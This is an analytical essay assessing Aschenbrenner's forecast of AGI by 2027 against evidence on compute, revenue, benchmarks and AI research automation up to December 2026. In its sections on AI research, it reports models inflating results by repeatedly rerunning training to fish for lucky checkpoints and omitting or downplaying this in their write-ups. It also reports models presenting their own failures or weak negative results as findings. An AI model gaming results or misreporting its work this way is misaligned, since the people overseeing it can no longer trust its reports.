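OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. That day, in *GPT-5 hot take*, Marcus saw "good progress on many fronts" but no giant leap, and wrote that AGI in 2027 seemed more remote by the day. He was much harsher two days later in *GPT-5*, where he pointed out that people had seen GPT-3 and GPT-4 as radical advances, whereas GPT-5 was barely better than the previous month's Grok 4, and worse on a newer version of the ARC-AGI puzzles.

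Marcus also attributed the models' failures to a general weakness on problems unlike those in their training data. GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess, and he cited an Arizona State University study that found step-by-step reasoning to be brittle on such unfamiliar problems. He had reported the same weakness in the neural networks of 1998. This explanation is much more useful than a list of wrong answers because it predicts where the next model should fail.

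In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Mowshowitz replied that GPT-5 was on trend. It was a small step from o3 but a very large one from the original GPT-4, which he argued is the right comparison for judging a generation of progress. OpenAI had released only GPT-3.5 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but GPT-4o, o1, o3 and strong models from other companies all came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no single release looked dramatic. He also cited the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) 2.3%.

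His other reply was that GPT-5 can't show scaling has failed, because OpenAI hadn't scaled it up. Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had been about 2 OOMs larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern.

Marcus answered that GPT-5 was surely bigger than GPT-4, and that if it wasn't, OpenAI must know that scaling had reached diminishing returns. The second argument has some merit, because a company that passes up a much larger training run thinks it can get more for its money elsewhere. But he counts GPT-5 against scaling whether or not OpenAI scaled it, so neither possibility could have helped the other side.

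Epoch AI's figures provide better evidence for Marcus. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than 3 times its training compute. Growth of 0.5 OOM a year would have brought them to about 18 times. The largest training runs did keep growing, by a factor of 5 a year, but they didn't necessarily produce the best models, so even someone who knew the compute trend perfectly would have had trouble predicting which models would lead.

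Marcus and Mowshowitz were closer on 2027 than they sounded, since neither thought the world was on course for AGI by then. Marcus thought AGI was perhaps 8 to 15 years away. Mowshowitz's loosely held guess was 2031, and he would have bet heavily against 2027 but did not rule it out. A commenter on the post, Thane Ruthenis, called rapid progress in AI "indisputable" but was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI.

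### An audit of the inputs

In June 2025, between these two releases, Nathan Delisle published an audit of the essay on the forum LessWrong. He took public estimates for each quantity that Aschenbrenner had projected and compared them with where the projection should have been after a year. For training compute he started from GPT-4, at 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, and drew a line rising by half an OOM a year:

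expected compute = 2.1×10²⁵ × 10^(0.5 × years since March 2023)

| Quantity | Projection | Delisle's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.5 OOM a year | Grok 3 about 0.4 OOM above the line; several others 0.2 to 0.5 below |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 OOM a year | About 0.55 a year (0.2 to 0.8) |
| Unhobbling | 0.5 OOM a year, as Delisle reads the essay | About 0.56 a year (0.2 to 0.9) |
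| Largest training cluster | About 300,000 H100 chips by mid-2025 | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| Yearly AI investment | About $300 billion | About $320 billion from four companies, not all of it for AI |
| Leading company's AI revenue | $10 billion a year by early 2025, doubling every six months | Microsoft at $13 billion in January, but growing more slowly |

Delisle concludes that the data broadly support Aschenbrenner. That seems right for investment, chip production and electricity, all of which he found close to schedule. But the largest clusters were clearly behind. Companies were buying plenty of chips, so Delisle attributes the delay to the difficulty of wiring, cooling and powering so many in one place.

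The findings on the three drivers are much less certain. For example, Delisle puts GPT-4.5 below the compute line, but if the model used ten times GPT-4's compute, as tmychow assumes, it was almost exactly on the line. The companies don't publish their compute figures, and a different guess can easily move a model by a third of an OOM.

The algorithmic estimate has a more basic problem, which is that Delisle spreads the savings over too short a period. He multiplies together the savings from better optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), from sparse models that use only part of their network at a time, and from better data, for a total of between 3.5 and about 10 times. He then spreads that total over "the 15 months since GPT-4", but GPT-4 was 27 months old by June 2025. Over 27 months, the same savings come to roughly 0.25 to 0.45 OOM a year, which is below Aschenbrenner's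 rate. Even that may be too high, because one commenter objected that few optimizers that promise big savings end up in large training runs.

Delisle admits that his figure for unhobbling is heuristic and unrigorous. In one of his examples, reinforcement learning alone raised the AIME score of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek from 15.6% to 71%. He calls this a 4.5-fold jump and treats such gains as multipliers of effective compute. But a model that started at 50% could at most have doubled its score, however much it had learned.

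Delisle checked whether the left side of the chart had moved as predicted, and he says that whether the inputs produce proportional abilities is outside his scope. Marcus objected mainly to the axis that turns OOMs into human levels of ability, so even a flawless audit of this kind couldn't have answered his objection.

### Does unhobbling count?

*Retrospective Book Review*, an October 2025 review of Aschenbrenner's essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, finds him apparently wrong about base models, since GPT-4.5 was underwhelming, but "quite good" on unhobbling. The reviewer thought the leap to o3 was at least as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He was therefore confused about how to score the forecast if the predicted abilities arrive by the end of 2027, but only because of unhobbling.

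There is a good case that Aschenbrenner anticipated the rise of test-time compute. Unhobbling was one of his three drivers from the start, and he warned readers that it was "completely wrong" to imagine the future as a chatbot with a bigger model inside. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counts the rise of test-time compute among the essay's dated forecasts. It would be odd to mark Aschenbrenner down because something he predicted mattered more than he expected.

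The case against Aschenbrenner's method is that neither his OOM total nor his chart includes unhobbling. He told readers that AGI by 2027 required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". If unhobbling produced most of the progress, he was right about what would happen because he judged well what researchers would try next, not because he counted the OOMs.

The case against Aschenbrenner is stronger as a criticism of his method, which was Marcus's target. Part of unhobbling can now be counted, because labs can measure the computation they spend on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this computation could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of the computation used for pretraining, it would match pretraining in eight months, and after that it could grow only as fast as the whole training budget. Such a brief period of rapid growth is a poor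 basis for a forecast several years ahead.

Progress was also uneven across the abilities Aschenbrenner wanted to unhobble. He had considered computer use the most straightforward of them. By October 2025, the AGI Friday reviewer was getting real help with math from GPT-5, but agents given tasks on the open internet still mostly failed.

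## Where the forecast stood in December 2026

In December 2026, Aschenbrenner's deadline was about 13 months away. His essay contains separate forecasts about inputs, problem-solving and jobs, and some had so far been much more accurate than others.

### Chips and revenue

In mid-2025, Delisle found the largest training clusters well behind schedule, but they later caught up. In September 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in operation, at 946 megawatts. Aschenbrenner had expected a 10-gigawatt cluster in about 2028 and a tenfold increase every two years, which implies about 1 gigawatt in 2026, very close to Epoch AI's figure.

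Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is a factor of 2.5 a year, or 0.4 OOM, slightly below the 0.5 OOM a year that Aschenbrenner assumed for training compute. The comparison is rough because companies also use these chips to run models for customers.

Aschenbrenner had also expected one company to reach $100 billion in yearly AI revenue by mid-2026. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) counts $100 billion by July for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so the larger of the two had at least $50 billion. Aschenbrenner assumed that revenue would double every six months, which makes his forecast at most about six months early. Superforecasters had expected the two companies to reach only $90 billion combined by the end of the year. Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts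 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little, except for company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic.

Being right about inputs doesn't show when AGI will arrive, though. Jean-Stanislas Denain and two colleagues discuss Aschenbrenner's chart in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a paper from Epoch AI, the organization whose figures he used for the left-hand axis. They write that inputs are only rough proxies for abilities, and that a forecaster has to go on "vibes" to say how much compute would match the best AI researchers. Marcus makes the same objection to the right-hand axis.

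### Original mathematics

Aschenbrenner expected AI to outperform people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by about 2025 or 2026, and in mathematics it did. The AI newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year.

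Models also began to prove theorems that nobody had proved before. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

In 2024 Marcus complained that GPT-4 didn't produce original ideas like those smart high schoolers bring to science fairs. That may have been a fair criticism of GPT-4, but it no longer applies to the best models. The new proofs are also evidence against his more general explanation that models fail on problems unlike those in their training data, since no training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had also criticized GPT-5 for its score on a newer version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, but GPT-6 Astra has since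 scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an even later version.

Marcus's guess that test-time compute would work best in closed domains such as math has held up much better. A program can check every line of a formal proof but not whether a research question was worth asking, so it matters a great deal how far progress in math carries over to other work.

### Research that no program can grade

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an AI paper that wasn't yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, additional computing power for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original paper had spent months on the question, and they graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

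Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their work overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings.

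Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterward. When AI reviewers criticized a study's design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Across dozens of revisions, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, yet both stopped early with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

These agents had extra time and money but didn't use them effectively, which counts against Aschenbrenner's guess that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough for models to make good use of extra thinking time.

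Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the numerically scored task of inventing a technique for training a language model further after its initial training on text. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip) and no internet access.

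On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training, and after Owen and Bye adjusted for that, only 15% remained. Even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. The transcripts show that both recognized this effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up.

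The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still didn't match its results. The difficulty was therefore both coming up with the idea and making it work.

Owen and Bye set a demanding standard, because SDPO is a published success that most human researchers would probably fail to match if they spent 3,000 GPU-hours on an idea of their own. The exaggeration is a more serious problem for a lab that wants to automate research, because someone has to recheck everything in the model's reports.

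The political scientists Hall and Myers found a similar gap in the newest models in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (November 2026). The models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. However, Hall and Myers also cite broader analyses which contend that AI's taste in experiments has improved quickly since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

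### How much AI speeds up AI research

A model that can't manage a whole research project may still save researchers a lot of time. In a pilot experiment described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covered only one task, whose results are easy to check by timing the script.

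The best evidence from inside a lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main numbers:

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with the previous 19 months | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
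| The same, across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, for models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Share of Anthropic's current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

These figures apply to well-specified tasks, where models are strongest. Outsiders can't check them properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had been unsure what to report. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of that document, Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup had already exceeded a factor of 2.

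Even a factor of two is far below the factor of ten or more that Aschenbrenner expected from automated researchers, but he expected that after AGI. A factor of two before AGI is considerable support for the idea that AI will speed up its own development.

As of December 2026, no leading lab's model clearly met Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived. The evidence better fits the description given by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called the model an automated research intern.

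Google DeepMind says its Gemini 4 Argon hasn't reached either of the company's warning levels for automating or accelerating AI research. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing such a threshold by late 2027. That forecast is about a company's announcement rather than AGI itself, but it is a reasonable example of what Aschenbrenner's "strikingly plausible" could mean.

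### The remote worker

METR also estimates how long a task AI can complete, counting the time that a skilled person would need. Import AI (2026) lists the lengths at which successive models succeeded about half the time, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the latest figure:

| Date | Model | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
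| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a work week |

METR now estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If that continued for another 13 months, the length would grow about 12-fold, to roughly three months of work. Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker only needs to work alone for weeks, so on this measure it would arrive before his deadline.

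METR's time horizon is a much better trend to extrapolate than effective compute, because it measures something that models can do. But it is the length of task that models complete only half the time, and a company wouldn't keep an employee who failed that often. The tasks also tend to be ones that a program can check. In its November update, METR added some that need more judgment, and models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

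Marcus's original complaints included that models were unreliable, and they remain so even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when a question counted only if they answered it and its close variants correctly every time. Most of the errors involved reading images, so the problem is more serious for agents that have to look at a screen than for those that write code.

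In the most direct test, Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own employees' tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch AI would apply to an employee. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

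Hong and colleagues would have rejected every submission or sent it back for revision, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the models can do 65% of the tasks. Nor does it mean that they are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the remaining standards may be the hardest. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and leaving out tasks that models have mastered lowers the average. In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees.

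These results help explain why AI has had only a modest effect on employment. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, although employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If someone has to check and repair everything a model produces, the company still needs that person. A model that meets 95% of the standards could therefore have almost the same effect on employment as one that meets 65%, while a small improvement beyond 95% could have a much larger effect.

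Weak employment effects so far are roughly what Aschenbrenner predicted when he wrote that the economic effect would come suddenly. They are good evidence that drop-in remote workers aren't yet in wide use, but a poor guide to whether such workers will exist in a year, because companies take time to adopt new technology and employment also depends on many things besides AI.

### Aschenbrenner's new forecast

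Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, that invests in AI. On November 24, 2026, he sent its investors a letter of more than 160 pages, which soon leaked. He expects "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina (2026), *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. In 2024 he expected it by the end of the decade, so he is now more specific and, if anything, more confident.

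His reasoning has changed too. The 2024 calculation mostly extended existing trends, with AI speeding up research only after AGI arrived. In the letter, he argues that the speed-up has already begun. He expects 2027 alone to bring two to six years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three, according to 晓静's (2026) *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, an account for the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology.

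Aschenbrenner estimates that progress is already 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it used to be. For 2027 to bring three years of progress at the old pace, the average pace that year would have to be 1.5 to 2 times what it is now. If METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is closer to the truth, the pace would have to more than double.

Much of his evidence again consists of inputs. At Anthropic, AI agents work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and each engineer delivers more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. METR estimates that the rate at which Anthropic's models improve only about doubled over roughly the same period, so a 45-fold increase in code evidently brings far less than a 45-fold increase in progress.

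He expects the leading AI labs to have more than $1 trillion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2027, a forecast that will be easy to check. Todd counted $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, so their revenue would have to double about every five months to reach $1 trillion by then.

Aschenbrenner has a large financial interest in the forecast. His fund's biggest private investment is Anthropic, and he also owns shares in memory-chip makers and power suppliers, which gain value if other investors come to agree with him. The fund isn't accepting new money, but after a bad quarter he has to persuade his current investors to stay.

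The fund lost 67% in July, when its bets on AI stocks with borrowed money went wrong, and it sold most of its publicly traded investments to the financial firm Citadel. It lost 65% over the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, so it must have multiplied its investors' money more than five times between January and June.

The gains and losses are both poor tests of when AGI will arrive. AI stocks can rise because companies are buying more chips, whether or not those chips produce an automated researcher. They can also fall temporarily while the technology improves on schedule, and borrowing makes a temporary fall much more dangerous. For example, an investor who holds $3 of stock for every $1 of their own loses two thirds of their money when prices fall by 22%. If the lender then forces them to sell, they are left with that loss even if they are right about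 2028.

### Marcus's bet

Some people who doubted Aschenbrenner's date now doubt it less. When Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about GPT-5, he would have bet heavily against AGI in 2027. By November 2026, he thought that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued, but added, "We also might not" (*AI #195*, 2026).

Marcus wrote in August 2025 that AGI in 2027 seemed more remote by the day. He also has a bet about it with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Their December 2024 article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

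At those odds, an ordinary bettor in Brundage's position would need to be about 91% sure of winning. But both men have promised to donate their share whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake. They also warn readers not to take the odds as a sign that Marcus has doubts.

Four of the tasks are ones that an ordinary adult might manage:

- following the plot of a new movie
- answering questions about a new novel
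- writing accurate short biographies and obituaries
- learning almost any new video game within hours

Two of the tasks require expertise. They are writing legal briefs without inventing cases and reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

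A panel of judges will decide the bet, and they may take months. Converting proofs looks achievable after the work on the Riemann hypothesis, although the bet requires success on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of math. The discovery task is harder to call because the judges would have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery and whether Claude's work with Alpoge was done with "little or no human involvement".

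The bet is also a poor test of Aschenbrenner's forecast. Suppose AI can do everything on the list except write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays, and make Nobel-caliber discoveries. It would score seven out of ten and Marcus would win, even if it could do all the work of an ordinary AI researcher.
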